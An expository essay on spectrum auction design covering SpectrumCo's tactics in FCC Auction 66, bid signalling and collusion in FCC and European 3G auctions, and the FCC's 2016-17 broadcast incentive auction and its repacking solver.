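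### Forecasting prices from budgets

A bidder who knew the final prices would have no exposure problem. Before Auction 66, analysts' estimates of the total revenue ranged from $7 billion to $15 billion, which was far too wide to help SpectrumCo decide whether to stay in. Its advisers found they could narrow the range once bidding had begun. They looked at how much money the bidders had, whereas auction theory normally starts from what the items are worth to the bidders.

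Companies usually raise or set aside the money for a big spectrum auction in advance. A company that could use many different licences will then spend nearly all of its budget on whichever ones turn out to be the best value. As prices rise, it bids on fewer licences, but the total of its standing high bids and new bids in each round levels off near its budget. If companies like this hold most of the money in the auction, the total for all bidders levels off near the final revenue while prices are still low.

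For example, suppose the high bids on all the licences total $10 billion, while all the bids together total $15 billion. Demand is then one and a half times supply at current prices, and the forecast for final revenue is $15 billion. Now suppose bidders without fixed budgets hold a third of the money, and that when prices rise they might cut back about twice as sharply as the others, or only half as sharply. Revenue would still end up within 10 percent of $15 billion. If no bidder had a fixed budget, the same uncertainty would give a range from about $12 billion to $24 billion.

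The records of ten FCC auctions held between 1999 and 2006 mostly fit this pattern. In eight of them, total bids reached 90 percent of final revenue while the high bids still added up to less than half of it. But a bidder can't know during the auction that total bids have reached that point, and has to judge whether they have really stopped rising. In some of the smaller auctions, total bids peaked well above final revenue.

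In Auction 66, total bids peaked at $14.2 billion in round 11, about 2 percent above the final figure. At the end of round 12, the high bids came to only about $5.7 billion.

### The play

Early bidding centred on the regional licences. The FCC had set starting prices roughly in proportion to bandwidth and population, and since almost everyone bid the minimum, prices rose at the same pace across the country. Minimum bids were rising by 20 percent a round, with a round every two hours. This was a problem for SpectrumCo because spectrum in the Northeast and the West would end up costing far more than spectrum in the Mississippi valley, so bidding on the interior would finish first. SpectrumCo might buy the interior licences before it learned whether it could afford New York.

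On the morning of Monday, August 14, in round 9, SpectrumCo made the highest bids the rules allowed on every regional licence for the Northeast and the West. Prices there doubled, from about $0.20 to $0.40 per MHz-pop (one megahertz of spectrum covering one person). The advisers called this the "shake-out" tactic. SpectrumCo would have been content to win at those prices but didn't expect to. It mainly wanted to find out how high prices on the coasts would go, and it had timed the bids to give its rivals only a few hours to respond.

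Wireless DBS, a joint venture of the satellite television companies DirecTV and EchoStar, had the same problem as SpectrumCo because it also wanted national coverage. According to InternetNews' *FOR SALE*, it had deposited $972.5 million, compared with SpectrumCo's $637.9 million. Rough budget estimates made before the auction suggested that at most one of them could succeed. Wireless DBS now had to decide within hours whether to raise its bids by hundreds of millions of dollars, and senior managers at both parent companies had to agree. It first used a waiver to gain time. Its bids then fell from $2.0 billion in round 12 to $196 million in round 13, and it soon left the auction without a licence.

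The sequence suggests that the jump bids drove Wireless DBS out, but other explanations are possible. Satellite Today's *DirecTV, Echostar Fall Back In U.S. Government Spectrum Auction* (2006) reported that Wireless DBS held the high bid on 12 licences after five rounds and on only four after eight, before SpectrumCo's jump. Its bids still came to $2.0 billion three rounds after the jump, which counts against an earlier retreat. Next TV's *Critic* reported that the economist Gregory Rose, in studies for a non-profit law firm, blamed "retaliatory" bids by cable and telephone companies against several newcomers. Since SpectrumCo's owners were mostly cable companies, Rose and the advisers may partly be describing the same bids. Wireless DBS itself complained to the FCC that the rules put new entrants at a disadvantage.

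Other companies soon outbid SpectrumCo on the coasts, and it turned to the forecast. By Monday evening the high bids totalled just over $5 billion on the regional licences and $737 million on all the smaller ones, even though the smaller licences covered more spectrum. If the bidders had only about $14 billion between them and were spending so much of it on the regional licences, the smaller ones would have to sell cheaply. SpectrumCo switched to the smaller licences on Tuesday morning, before any other major bidder did.

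By the middle of Wednesday, bids on the regional licences had reached $7.6 billion, or $0.67 per MHz-pop. The forecast left at most $6.7 billion for the smaller licences, or $0.47 per MHz-pop. They eventually sold for $6.2 billion.

SpectrumCo now had to assemble a national network from 176 areas, so it faced the exposure problem again on a smaller scale. It began with the big cities, bidding there for 30 megahertz in two bands although it needed only 20. It defended its licences in the wider band against every challenge and gradually let rivals take the narrower one. That freed eligibility, which it used to bid for licences in the smaller towns.

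The budget theory also gave SpectrumCo a reason to let some of those towns go. A rival that spent money on Lexington, Kentucky, would have less to spend on other licences. SpectrumCo was buying about 40 percent of the spectrum in the smaller licences, so it could expect to save about 40 percent of the Lexington price elsewhere. But it gave way almost nowhere, because a concession might encourage another bidder to bid against it in New York, where one more round could cost $50 million.

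### How much it saved, and why

SpectrumCo paid $2.378 billion for licences covering 91 percent of the US population. At the average price that Verizon, T-Mobile, Cingular and MetroPCS paid, the same quantity of spectrum would have cost more than $3.5 billion. Bulow and colleagues report the difference as a saving of $1.1 billion.

The figure depends on whom SpectrumCo is compared with. The four companies paid very different prices:

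| Bidder | Total paid ($ billion) | Price per MHz-pop |
|---|---|---|
| SpectrumCo | 2.38 | $0.45 |
| Cingular | 1.33 | $0.55 |
| T-Mobile | 4.18 | $0.63 |
| Verizon | 2.81 | $0.73 |
| MetroPCS | 1.39 | $0.96 |

MetroPCS bought mostly in dense cities, where spectrum costs more. Without MetroPCS in the comparison, the saving falls to about $1.0 billion, and at Cingular's price alone it would be about $0.5 billion. Comparing licences for the same city is fairer, and it shows a real but uneven discount. In the FCC's final results, SpectrumCo paid 36 percent less per megahertz in New York than MetroPCS paid for a licence covering the same area. It paid 30 percent less than Cingular in Chicago, but only 6 percent less than T-Mobile in Los Angeles.

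Peter Cramton, an economist at the University of Maryland, explained the high regional prices differently in a paper that Verizon Wireless paid for. Cramton (2007) called the difference an "aggregation risk premium", the extra that companies pay for a large licence to avoid the risk of ending up with a patchwork. On this view, Verizon paid more to avoid that risk, and SpectrumCo paid less because it accepted it. Verizon wanted large licences in the next auction, so Cramton, like SpectrumCo's expert, was working for a client with a stake in the argument. But the premium can explain only part of the gap, because the New York and Chicago comparisons involve small licences on both sides.

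The advisers needed theory to see that SpectrumCo should push up the coastal prices first. An experienced bidder might have sensed the danger of buying the interior too early, but the model showed why SpectrumCo would benefit from bidding aggressively for licences it did not expect to win.

The forecast relied more on past auctions than on theory. No theorem implies that companies will set fixed budgets, and Bulow and colleagues were not sure why they do. They mention a successful bidder that valued a Chicago licence at $30 per person, give or take $60. They suggest that when estimates are this uncertain, a company may do better to fix a sum and let its bidding team look for the best buys.

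The designers of the 1994 auctions had worried that senior managers at large companies need days to change a billion-dollar decision, and SpectrumCo timed its jump bids to take advantage of that delay. Its advisers also knew that satellite television had relatively more rural customers than cable, so a rise in city prices might be bad for Wireless DBS.

Bulow and colleagues accept that luck "surely contributed", and write that their tactics "put SpectrumCo in a position to be lucky". All the bids were public. If two or three of the big phone companies had made the same calculation that Tuesday, they would have moved to the smaller licences too, and most of the discount would have disappeared. The advisers suspect that these companies put less work into forecasting because they didn't have to decide whether to enter. The activity rule also made it awkward to switch from one large licence to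 several small ones.

Nobody can know what SpectrumCo would have won without this knowledge. It might have paid the same prices as its rivals, quit early like Wireless DBS or won licenses for only half the country. The budget theory suggests that SpectrumCo's rivals bore the cost. If every company was going to spend a fixed sum, the government's revenue hardly changed, and SpectrumCo gained because its rivals got less spectrum for their money.

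### Google and the limits of the forecast

The same forecast would have been about 30 percent too high in the FCC's next major sale, Auction 73, which ended in March 2008. Total bids peaked at $25.6 billion in round 27, but final revenue was $19.6 billion.

Much of the error came from Google. It had lobbied the FCC to require the winner of a group of licences called the C block to let customers use any device and any software. The FCC agreed, but said it would drop the requirement and offer the spectrum again if bids on the block didn't reach a reserve price of $4.6 billion. Google bid $4.7 billion on a national package and stopped as soon as Verizon outbid it.

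Two Google lawyers, Whitt and Faber (2008), wrote in *Cone of silence (finally) lifts on the spectrum auction* that reaching the reserve price had been the company's top priority. In ten rounds Google raised its own bid when nobody was bidding against it, which a bidder who just wanted the licences cheaply would have no reason to do. They added that Google had been prepared to win at a somewhat higher price.

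The budget theory assumes that a company outbid on one licence will spend the money on another. Google wanted the conditions more than the spectrum, so its $4.7 billion left the auction. Without that bid, the peak would have been $20.9 billion, within 7 percent of the final revenue. Google's likely plan was widely discussed before the auction, so a bidder who followed the industry news could have known to exclude its bid, but not from the bidding alone.

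### What happened to the licences and the jump bid

SpectrumCo never became the national competitor that its bidding had made possible. Comcast had little interest in building a network soon, according to RCR Wireless' *Verizon Wireless picks up AWS licenses from cable operators for cool $3.6B*, and the FCC could have revoked the licences if they stayed unused for too long. In December 2011 SpectrumCo agreed to sell 122 of them for $3.6 billion to Verizon Wireless, one of the companies it had outplayed. Comcast (2011) expected to receive about $2.3 billion of that. The FCC approved the sale in August 2012. SpectrumCo had paid $2.378 billion for its original 137 licences, so it made a decent return of about 7 percent a year.

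For Auction 73, the FCC had already restricted jump bids by allowing only one bid amount per round on most licences, because in its experience bidders used jump bids mainly to signal to one another. It also hid bidders' identities. It initially capped increases in the minimum bid at $100 million a round, after hearing that new entrants might not get approval for larger sums in time, but it refused requests to give consortia more waivers or to limit rounds per day.

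Bulow and colleagues doubted that the restriction on jump bids was wise. In their model, an entrant pays exactly what the licences are worth to the rivals it displaces, so the price path that is best for the entrant also produces the most total value. Any limit on the entrant's control of prices therefore makes the outcome worse on average.

The argument assumes that there is one entrant and that its rivals never bid strategically, but Auction 66 had two entrants. A rival that does bid strategically can use a jump bid to keep an entrant out. Suppose a pair of licences is worth 2 to an entrant and either one alone is worth nothing. One rival values the first licence at 1, and another values the second at some unknown amount between 0 and 3. If the second rival uses a jump bid to raise the price of the first licence to 1 early on, the entrant will quit, because it would have to pay 1 for the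 first licence and could expect to gain only 2/3 from going on to buy the second. The second rival then gets the second licence for nothing, even when the pair is worth more to the entrant than to the two rivals.

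## Spectrum auctions that failed: bid signalling and too few bidders

In 1999 Germany sold ten blocks of mobile phone spectrum in a simultaneous ascending auction that ended after two rounds. Only two companies, Mannesmann and T-Mobil, had a serious chance. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10, and T-Mobil's first bids were lower. Each new bid had to beat the old one by at least 10 percent, and 18.18 million plus 10 percent is almost exactly 20 million. In the second round T-Mobil bid 20 million on blocks 1 to 5 and did not bid on the others. Mannesmann did not outbid it, so each company got half the spectrum at the same low price. *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2002) quotes a T-Mobil manager who said that the companies had no agreement, but that T-Mobil had interpreted Mannesmann's first bid "as an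 offer".

In a sealed-bid auction, T-Mobil would have seen the offer too late to accept it. Klemperer's *Using and Abusing Economic Theory* (2002) takes a list of conditions for collusion from an industrial economics textbook. Firms need an obvious way to divide the market, a way to agree on the division, the ability to detect and punish cheating, and a way to keep outsiders out. An ascending auction of several items can meet all of these conditions. Firms can divide the blocks between them and use their bids to propose who gets which. Cheating is also easy to see and punish, which had been the argument for sealed bids in 1994. If T-Mobil had bid on blocks 6 to 10, Mannesmann could have pushed up the price of blocks 1 to 5.

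Bidders may be able to keep prices low without signalling to each other. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe a model with two identical items and two bidders. Each bidder values the two items equally, at an amount drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, and the price rises from zero until the two together want no more than two items. If both settle for one item at the start, a bidder who values each item at 60 gains 60. To win both, that bidder must wait for the rival to drop out. The rival's value is below 60 with probability 0.6 and then averages 30, leaving an average gain of 30 on each item, so holding out for both brings an average gain of 0.6 × 2 × 30 = 36. Settling is better for any value below 100, and this is true for both bidders, so the auction ends immediately at a price of zero, even if one bidder values the items far more than the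 other does.

### Licence numbers in the bids

A real sale of many different licences has no such obvious split, so messages become useful. Between August 1996 and January 1997 the FCC sold 1,479 mobile phone licences, three in each of 493 numbered markets. Companies bid in whole dollars, and on a bid of several hundred thousand dollars the last three digits cost next to nothing. The phone company US West and a rival, McLeod, both wanted a licence for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. McLeod also held the high bids on licences for Waterloo and Marshalltown in Iowa, at $287,000 and $56,000. Cramton and Schwartz reconstructed what happened next:

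| Round | Licence | Bidder | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | Rochester | McLeod | $795,000 |
| 59 | Rochester | US West | $875,000 |
| 59 | Waterloo | US West | $313,378 |
| 60 | Waterloo | McLeod | $345,000 |
| 62 | Rochester | McLeod | $963,000 |
| 64 | Rochester | US West | $1,059,000 |
| 64 | Marshalltown | US West | $62,378 |
| 65 | Marshalltown | McLeod | $69,000 |

US West had shown no interest in Waterloo before round 59, when it placed a bid whose last three digits identified Rochester, the licence it wanted McLeod to stop bidding for. McLeod had to offer $58,000 more to get Waterloo back. When McLeod bid for Rochester again, US West bid against it in Marshalltown in the same way, and McLeod gave up on Rochester. US West paid nothing for these retaliatory bids because McLeod outbid it on both Iowa licences.

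Bidders could signal without using the digits of their bids. NextWave was competing with NorthCoast for Canton, Ohio, and bid $861,000 in round 160. NorthCoast responded by bidding $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had held the high bid of $1,217,000 for more than a hundred rounds. NorthCoast ended many of its bids in 011, so those digits were just a signature. NextWave took Harrisburg back for $1,473,000 and let NorthCoast have Canton for $947,011.

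Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids and found 37 such episodes. In 19 of them, the company that sent the signal won the licence. Only six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, but they won about 40 percent of the spectrum. On the two bands open to companies of any size, they paid $2.50 per head of population, while everyone else paid $4.34. Yet the licences they had signalled about didn't sell for noticeably less than similar ones. Cramton and Schwartz suspect that companies signalled mostly over the most contested licences, and that the threat of punishment kept prices down elsewhere. That's plausible, and if it's right, the total cost to the government is very hard to measure. They stress that their evidence is circumstantial and that they can't know what the bidders intended.

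Klemperer recommends simple remedies for bid signalling: round numbers, fixed increments and anonymous bids. The FCC later adopted similar rules. In SpectrumCo's auction, bidders had to choose from nine set amounts, so they could not encode a market number in the digits of a bid.

### Nine sales of similar licences

A seller can also lose most of its revenue before the first bid. In 2000 and 2001, nine west European countries auctioned licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phones. Analysts mostly assumed that the licences were worth about the same per head everywhere, with some allowance for a country's wealth, size and location. Klemperer's *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (2001) compares the results:

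| Country | Date | On sale | Bidders | Revenue per head (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | March–April 2000 | 5 licences | 13 | 650 |
| Netherlands | July 2000 | 5 licences | 6 | 170 |
| Germany | July–August 2000 | 12 blocks | 7 | 615 |
| Italy | October 2000 | 5 licences | 6 | 240 |
| Austria | November 2000 | 12 blocks | 6 | 100 |
| Switzerland | November–December 2000 | 4 licences | 4 | 20 |
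| Belgium | March 2001 | 4 licences | 3 | 45 |
| Greece | July 2001 | 4 licences | 3 | 45 |
| Denmark | September 2001 | 4 licences | 5 | 95 |

Klemperer was the British government's principal auction theorist, so he is partly marking his own work.

The British government at first expected to have only four licences to sell, and the country already had four mobile phone companies. Because these companies had customers and masts, they could outbid almost any newcomer in an ascending auction, so newcomers might not enter. Klemperer and his colleagues planned what they called an Anglo-Dutch auction. The price would rise until five bidders were left, and those five would then make sealed bids for the four licences. A newcomer that got that far would have a real chance of winning, because the established companies would have to guess how much to bid.

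Then a fifth licence became available. No company could win more than one licence, so at least one had to go to a newcomer, and the government switched to an ordinary ascending auction. The limit also meant that bidders couldn't divide the licences among themselves as Mannesmann and T-Mobil had done. Nine newcomers entered, and the sale raised £22.5 billion. The government had started planning in 1997 and deliberately held the world's first 3G auction, when nobody yet knew which newcomers were strong.

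The Netherlands copied the final British rules three months later, but it had five licences and five established companies. Several strong foreign firms, including Deutsche Telekom and Hutchison, became partners of Dutch companies instead of bidding against them. Only one newcomer, Versatel, took part. During the bidding Telfort, one of the established companies, sent Versatel a letter threatening to sue for damages if it continued. Telfort argued that Versatel knew it would lose and must be trying to drive up its rivals' costs. The government did nothing, perhaps because excluding Telfort would have left five bidders for five licences and ended the auction immediately. Versatel quit, and the sale brought in less than €3 billion, when the government had forecast almost €10 billion. Klemperer had predicted the lack of newcomers in a draft paper, which the Dutch press quoted before the auction,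 so his explanation is more convincing than one produced afterwards.

Italy tried to prevent the same outcome by reserving the right to withdraw a licence unless serious bidders outnumbered licences. Six companies entered the auction for five licences, which satisfied the rule, but one of them, Blu, dropped out within two days, when bidding was just above the reserve price.

The Swiss result was worse. The regulator had drawn up its rules with a consultancy that knew the American auctions. It chose a simultaneous ascending auction with a minimum price of 50 million francs per licence, according to ComCom's *IMT-2000/UMTS mobile radiocommunications licences* (2000). Per head of population, that minimum was about a thirtieth of what bidders had paid in Britain and Germany. The economists advising the government had wanted a high reserve price, which would protect revenue if few bidders came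 and make collusion less tempting, because companies gain less from ending an auction early if the price is already high. But politicians and officials tend to fear that an unsold licence will look like a failure, and Klemperer thinks the advisers should have expected the government to reject this advice.

A week before the Swiss auction was due to start on 13 November, nine companies were still interested. Weaker ones had good reason to leave, and at least one had already left after its consultants explained how small its chances were in an ascending auction. The government also allowed companies to join forces up to the last minute. On the eve of the sale, when only five were left, Sunrise and diAx announced a merger. The government called the sale off and tried to raise the minimum price, but Swissinfo reported that it failed. The remaining bidders argued that the government had to follow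 its own rules. Unlike the British government, it had not reserved the right to cancel. In December four companies bid for four licences. The auction lasted three rounds and raised 205 million francs, and only Orange paid more than the minimum (CNNfn, *Swiss get measly 3G price*, 2000).

The size of the shortfall depends on which forecast is used. Swiss officials had once talked of up to 10 billion francs, but had cut that to between 3 and 6 billion by the time Swissinfo published *Hopes dashed for massive mobile phone windfall*. Alexandrova and Northcott say the licences sold for a fifteenth of what the government had hoped, which fits the 3 billion forecast, while Klemperer's figure of one-fiftieth fits the 10 billion.

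Germany did almost as well as Britain, apparently because two bidders misunderstood each other. Each company needed two or three of the twelve blocks, so once one of the seven bidders dropped out, the remaining six could have taken two each and ended the auction. Mannesmann ended several bids with the digit 6, which observers read as a proposal that the six do this. Mannesmann seems to have expected T-Mobil to respond as it had in 1999. But T-Mobil had different advisers, who distrusted Mannesmann, and it kept bidding for a third block. When T-Mobil gave up, the six companies got two blocks each, but together they paid €15 billion more than if they had stopped earlier.

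Austria used nearly the same rules three months later. Before the sale, the largest phone company, Telekom Austria, said publicly that it would be content with two blocks but would bid for a third if a rival did. Each of the six bidders won two blocks for slightly more than the reserve price.

Denmark, like the Netherlands, had as many licences as established companies (four of each), but its designers had seen the Dutch result and read Klemperer's draft. They chose sealed bids, with all four winners paying the fourth-highest bid, and kept the number of bidders secret. They also arranged for fake bids, so that companies couldn't check on one another. A newcomer displaced one of the established firms, and revenue was almost double what most analysts had expected.

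### Falling share prices

A European index of telecom shares fell by more than a third between the British and Swiss auctions, and then by almost half before the Danish one. Licence values could fall even faster, because a licence is worth the expected revenue from 3G minus the cost of building the network, and both sums are large. Klemperer accepts that this explains the low prices of 2001, when analysts typically expected about 50 euros per head. He doesn't blame Belgium or Greece, where only the three established companies took part and paid a sensible reserve price.

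For 2000 the explanation is much weaker. The Dutch auction raised 170 euros per head, while the British auction before it raised 650 and the German auction after it raised 615. In January 2001, after the Swiss sale, two companies agreed to pay the French government the equivalent of 330 euros per head for licences it was allocating without an auction. The stock market also reacted to the Swiss rules themselves. The economist Roland Meeks found that Swisscom's shares jumped when the fifth bidder disappeared. The rise implied that investors now expected the winners to pay about 570 euros per head less, with a margin of error of 320 euros.

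It's harder to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the order of the sales. Weak companies learned from the British auction that they were weak, and no later sale attracted more than seven bidders. The same auction held in November would probably have drawn fewer bidders, so the British design deserves less credit than its revenue suggests. There is also no clear evidence that the cheap sales gave licences to the wrong companies. The revenue that the Swiss and Dutch governments lost went mostly to the winners' shareholders.

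### Which theory mattered

Klemperer concludes that "good auction design is mostly good elementary economics". A seller should worry first about attracting bidders and preventing collusion, while most of the advanced literature assumes a fixed number of bidders who don't collude. His main example of that literature is Milgrom and Weber's result that open bidding earns more when bidders' estimates are related, which he suspects helped persuade the Dutch to choose an ascending auction. If the licences were worth 700 euros per head to the bidders, he reckons this effect might explain why one auction raised 650 euros per head and another 640, but the actual results ranged from 650 down to 20.

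Sealed bids don't guarantee competition either. In 1991 Britain sold regional television franchises that way and required a detailed programming plan for each region. Most regions went for between £9 and £16 per head of population. In the Midlands only the existing broadcaster had prepared a plan, and it won with a bid of a twentieth of a penny per head.

The obvious reply to Klemperer is that entry and collusion are questions of theory too. The two-item example above is game theory, and other economists have shown that the German split of 1999 was an equilibrium. *A Stylized Model of the German UMTS Auction* formally models how rational bidders could push the price up to drive out a rival, fail, and regret it. Vickrey's 1961 paper already contained an example in which the weaker bidder sometimes wins a first-price auction, though he put it in an appendix. Klemperer agrees with much of this.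 He objects to what theorists chose to emphasise, and wants them to include the issues they have left out.

A laboratory experiment supports the reply. Before the 1999 German sale, economists advising one of the bidders ran a copy of the auction with human players. The players bid for all ten blocks and cut back only when their budgets forced them to, so the experiment did not predict what Mannesmann and T-Mobil would do. A textbook account of collusion would have been a better guide. In 1994, by contrast, Plott's students had revealed behaviour that theorists had not foreseen.

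Bidders can use auction theory too. Before the 1995 US sale of mobile licences, Pacific Telephone, the local phone company in California, hired a prominent auction theorist to give its competitors seminars on the winner's curse. The message was that anyone who outbid it in California would have overpaid. The Los Angeles licence then sold for $26 per head and the Chicago licence for $31, although the industry thought Los Angeles was more valuable. In 2000 Turkey set the reserve price of a second phone licence at the price paid for the first. One company bid so much for the first that nobody would buy the second, which left it with one fewer competitor.

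Hong Kong's government had four 3G licences to sell. Its advisers proposed that the price rise until only three bidders remained, with all exits kept secret. The last four would all pay the price at which the fourth dropped out. For a bidder this was the same as the Danish auction, and a strong company that bid high to shut out a newcomer risked raising its own price. The established companies lobbied for what they called a small change, which was to stop the price as soon as four bidders remained. The highest losing bid would then set the price, so strong companies could bid as high as they liked without that risk. The government agreed, and only four bidders entered, paying the reserve price. According to Klemperer, one of the companies said to have lobbied hardest was perfectly happy with the sealed-bid rules in Denmark, where it was a newcomer at the time.

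## The 2016 to 2017 incentive auction: theory joined to engineering data

By the 2010s the FCC had already assigned most of the useful radio frequencies in the United States, so any large new supply for mobile phones had to come from existing users. Television was the obvious source because only about 10 percent of households with a television used broadcast signals in 2010, and signals in the upper UHF frequencies, where many stations broadcast, travel far and pass through walls. But mobile companies need the same block of frequencies across a wide area, and the stations were scattered over dozens of channels.

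Suppose two stations, North and South, both use channel 4. North is worth 30 to its owner and South 20, and two rival mobile companies would each pay 100 for the channel. A sale would make everyone better off, but either owner can block it. North can demand nearly 80, the amount left after South gets its 20, and South can demand nearly 70. Their demands could total nearly 150 for a channel worth 100. The VCG mechanism doesn't solve this, because it pays the owners 80 and 70, and the government would have to cover the 50 shortfall.

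In 2012 Congress weakened the owners' position by defining what they owned. A station that didn't sell kept the right to reach its audience on some channel, but not necessarily its current one. Suppose the example also has a third station, Central, which uses channel 3, is worth 60 and interferes with both North and South. If North and South ask for too much, the government can buy Central and move them to channel 3, which they can share because they are far apart. Under VCG, North would then get 40 and South 30, which the mobile company's 100 would cover. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017), in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation*, use an example like this to explain the law. All three advised the FCC on the auction. According to INFORMS (2018), the professional society for operations research, the FCC's early feasibility studies helped persuade Congress to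 pass the law.

### Two linked auctions

The FCC bought licences from stations in a "reverse" auction, in which prices fell, and sold the cleared frequencies to mobile companies in a "forward" auction, in which prices rose.

In the reverse auction, the FCC offered each station a base price multiplied by its score. The score was proportional to the square root of the product of two numbers, the people the station reached and the stations it might interfere with. The highest opening offer was $900 million. The base price then fell round by round, and at each new offer an owner could accept or leave the auction for good. A station that left would stay on the air, perhaps on a new channel.

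Before cutting a station's price, the FCC's software checked whether the station would still fit into the remaining channels alongside every station that had left the auction or never joined it. If it fit, the price fell, and the owner could accept the new price or leave. If it didn't, the price froze, and the FCC would buy the station at the last price its owner had accepted. Without this check, an owner could have refused the lower price, and the FCC could have owed the station a channel it didn't have.

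Suppose the three stations from the earlier example again have one channel left for them, and Central has a score of 1.5 while the others have a score of 1. When the base price reaches 40, Central's offer is 60 and it leaves the auction. North and South no longer fit on the channel, so their prices freeze at 40 each and the FCC pays 80. If Central were worth only 42, North would leave first, at a base price of 30. Central's price would freeze at 45, while South, which can share a channel with North, would stay in until its price fell to 20. In both cases the FCC takes the less valuable side off the air. But if Central were worth 48, it would leave first, at a base price of 32, and the FCC would buy North and South, worth 50 together, even though closing Central would have lost less value. Leyton-Brown and colleagues point out that no descending auction can avoid every mistake of this kind,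 because North and South are useful to the buyer only as a pair.

Once the reverse auction had produced a total price, the FCC ran the forward auction. The proceeds had to cover the payments to stations, the cost of moving the others, the FCC's expenses and a contribution to a public-safety network, and they also had to reach a minimum price in the 40 largest areas. If they fell short, the FCC lowered the amount of spectrum it was trying to clear and ran both auctions again. Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, give the figures for the four stages:

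| Stage | Spectrum to clear (MHz) | Stations' total price ($ billion) | Mobile companies' offers ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 86.4 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 114 | 54.6 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 108 | 40.3 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 84 | 10.1 | 19.6 |

The mobile companies offered almost as much for 84 megahertz as for 126. Nearly all of the change was in the cost of buying out stations, because the last stations needed for a large target were extremely expensive.

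### Fitting the stations in

Assigning channels to stations is like colouring a map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour, with stations as the countries and channels as the colours. A small map is easy to colour, but the FCC had to fit most of 2,993 American and Canadian stations into 29 or more channels, and the number of conceivable assignments has about 4,300 digits. No known method solves every problem of this type quickly.

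Calculating the total interference under a single channel plan took days of computer time, so the FCC first simplified the test. It treated a station as adequately protected if no other single station disturbed reception for more than 0.5 percent of its audience. This let its engineers list about 2.7 million forbidden combinations before the auction, such as station A on channel 20 with station B on channel 21.

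The FCC also used the software only to check whether a workable plan existed, not to find the best one. TV Technology's *FCC Favors Feasibility Repacking Model* reported that the agency considered optimisation too slow to use during bidding. This choice ruled out VCG, which requires finding the best plan and then, for each winner, the best plan with that winner left out. Leyton-Brown and colleagues could not find the best national plan even after weeks of computing on large clusters.

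Even the simpler question would come up tens of thousands of times, with about a minute for each check. Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown built a solver for it called SATFC, which they describe in *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (2017). They translated each check into a long logical formula, with a true-or-false variable for every pairing of a station and a channel, and looked for values that broke none of the rules. Existing general-purpose programs for such formulas failed too often.

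The new solver only had to handle a fixed set of stations and forbidden combinations, not map colouring in general. Each check added one station to a group for which the software already had a working plan, so it could start by moving only the new station's neighbours. It could also reuse old answers, because any part of a group that fits will also fit, and any larger group containing one that doesn't fit will also fail. The team left 191 design settings open and had a computer search for the combinations that worked best on problems from the FCC's auction simulations. This produced eight programs with different strengths, which ran side by side.

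SATFC solved 96 percent of 10,000 hard test problems within a minute. The best existing program of the same kind solved 80 percent, and two leading commercial optimisation packages solved fewer than half. Such hard problems were rare. In more than 97 percent of the checks in the simulations, the new station could take a free channel without moving any other station.

The rare cases mattered a great deal because when the software ran out of time, the FCC treated the station as if it didn't fit and froze its price, possibly far too high. In national simulations, a crude checker that never moved other stations settled 98 percent of the checks, but the FCC's bill was 3.55 times as large. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design* that the best existing program, a fairer comparison, would have raised the bill by 22 to 45 percent. On the actual payments,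 that would be roughly $2 billion to $4.5 billion, if real stations behaved like the simulated ones. The people who built the solver and designed the auction ran these tests, but they have published the solver and their simulator for others to check.

### Results

The auction closed on March 30, 2017, and cleared 84 megahertz, of which 70 went to mobile companies and 14 to unlicensed uses such as wireless microphones. Gross revenue was $19.8 billion, according to TelecomTV's *FCC announces results of world's first broadcast incentive auction* (2017). The FCC paid $10.05 billion to 175 stations, of which 145 went off the air and 30 moved to the less desirable VHF channels. The Treasury's share was $7.3 billion and the allowance for moving costs was $1.75 billion, according to TV Technology's *987 Stations Displaced, 175 Broadcasters to Split $10 Billion*. In all, 987 stations had to change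 channel, and the FCC reported that they had cleared the band within the planned 39 months.

Unlike the revenue from an ordinary auction, these sums are evidence of a real gain, because the money passed between two users of the same frequencies. Both sides traded voluntarily, so the buyers valued the spectrum at no less than they paid, and most sellers presumably valued their licences at no more than they received. The difference between the two sums, after moving costs, is around $7 billion. This figure leaves out the loss to viewers of the stations that closed, which nobody has priced.

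It is harder to establish how close the auction came to the best possible result, because Newman and colleagues could calculate the VCG outcome only for 218 stations around New York. For those stations, the FCC's design lost about 5 percent more broadcasting value than the minimum possible loss and cost 24 percent less than VCG.

### One station or several

The best plan for an owner with one station was to stay in until the offer fell below the station's value, just as a bidder in an English auction stays in until the price rises above the item's value. The offer could never rise again, and the owner could always leave before it fell further. As *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) points out, anyone can see this without knowing how the FCC calculated its offers. Economists call such rules obviously strategy-proof. Many of the owners had never taken part in an auction, and under VCG they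 would have had to trust a calculation that nobody outside the FCC could check.

Under the actual rules, a UHF station could also take a smaller payment and move to a VHF channel, and once it had that option, no strategy was obviously best. The designers' simulations suggest that the option was worth the complication, because buying only UHF stations would have cost 23 to 32 percent more.

The simple rule also fails for anyone who owns several stations. In their theory of this kind of auction, Milgrom and Segal (2019) assume that each bidder has only one thing to sell. Doraszelski and colleagues give an example with three stations worth 500, 300 and 100, equal scores and room for only one of them on the air. The price starts at 900. If everyone bids truthfully, the station worth 500 leaves the auction first and the prices for the other two freeze at 500. Someone who owns those two makes a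 profit of 400 + 200 = 600. If that owner instead withholds the station worth 300 at the start, it takes the only channel and the prices for the other two freeze at 900. The owner then makes 800 on the station worth 100 and keeps the one worth 300. The FCC still buys two stations but pays 1,800 instead of 1,000.

Three private equity firms had bought 48 stations before the auction for at least $380 million. They sold 19 of them to the FCC for about $1.1 billion and soon resold another 26 to other buyers, at a loss of about $25 million. This is consistent with a plan to hold some stations back, but also with the FCC not needing them all. The firms were a small part of the problem, since they owned only 4 percent of chain-owned stations.

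To estimate the cost of withholding, Doraszelski and colleagues valued every eligible UHF station from financial records and simulated the auction with and without it. At the final target of 84 megahertz, withholding raised payments by an average of 13.5 percent, or $334 million. At the original target of 126 megahertz, it raised them by 42.4 percent. Owners with a single station gained almost as much as the chains, even though they withheld nothing themselves.

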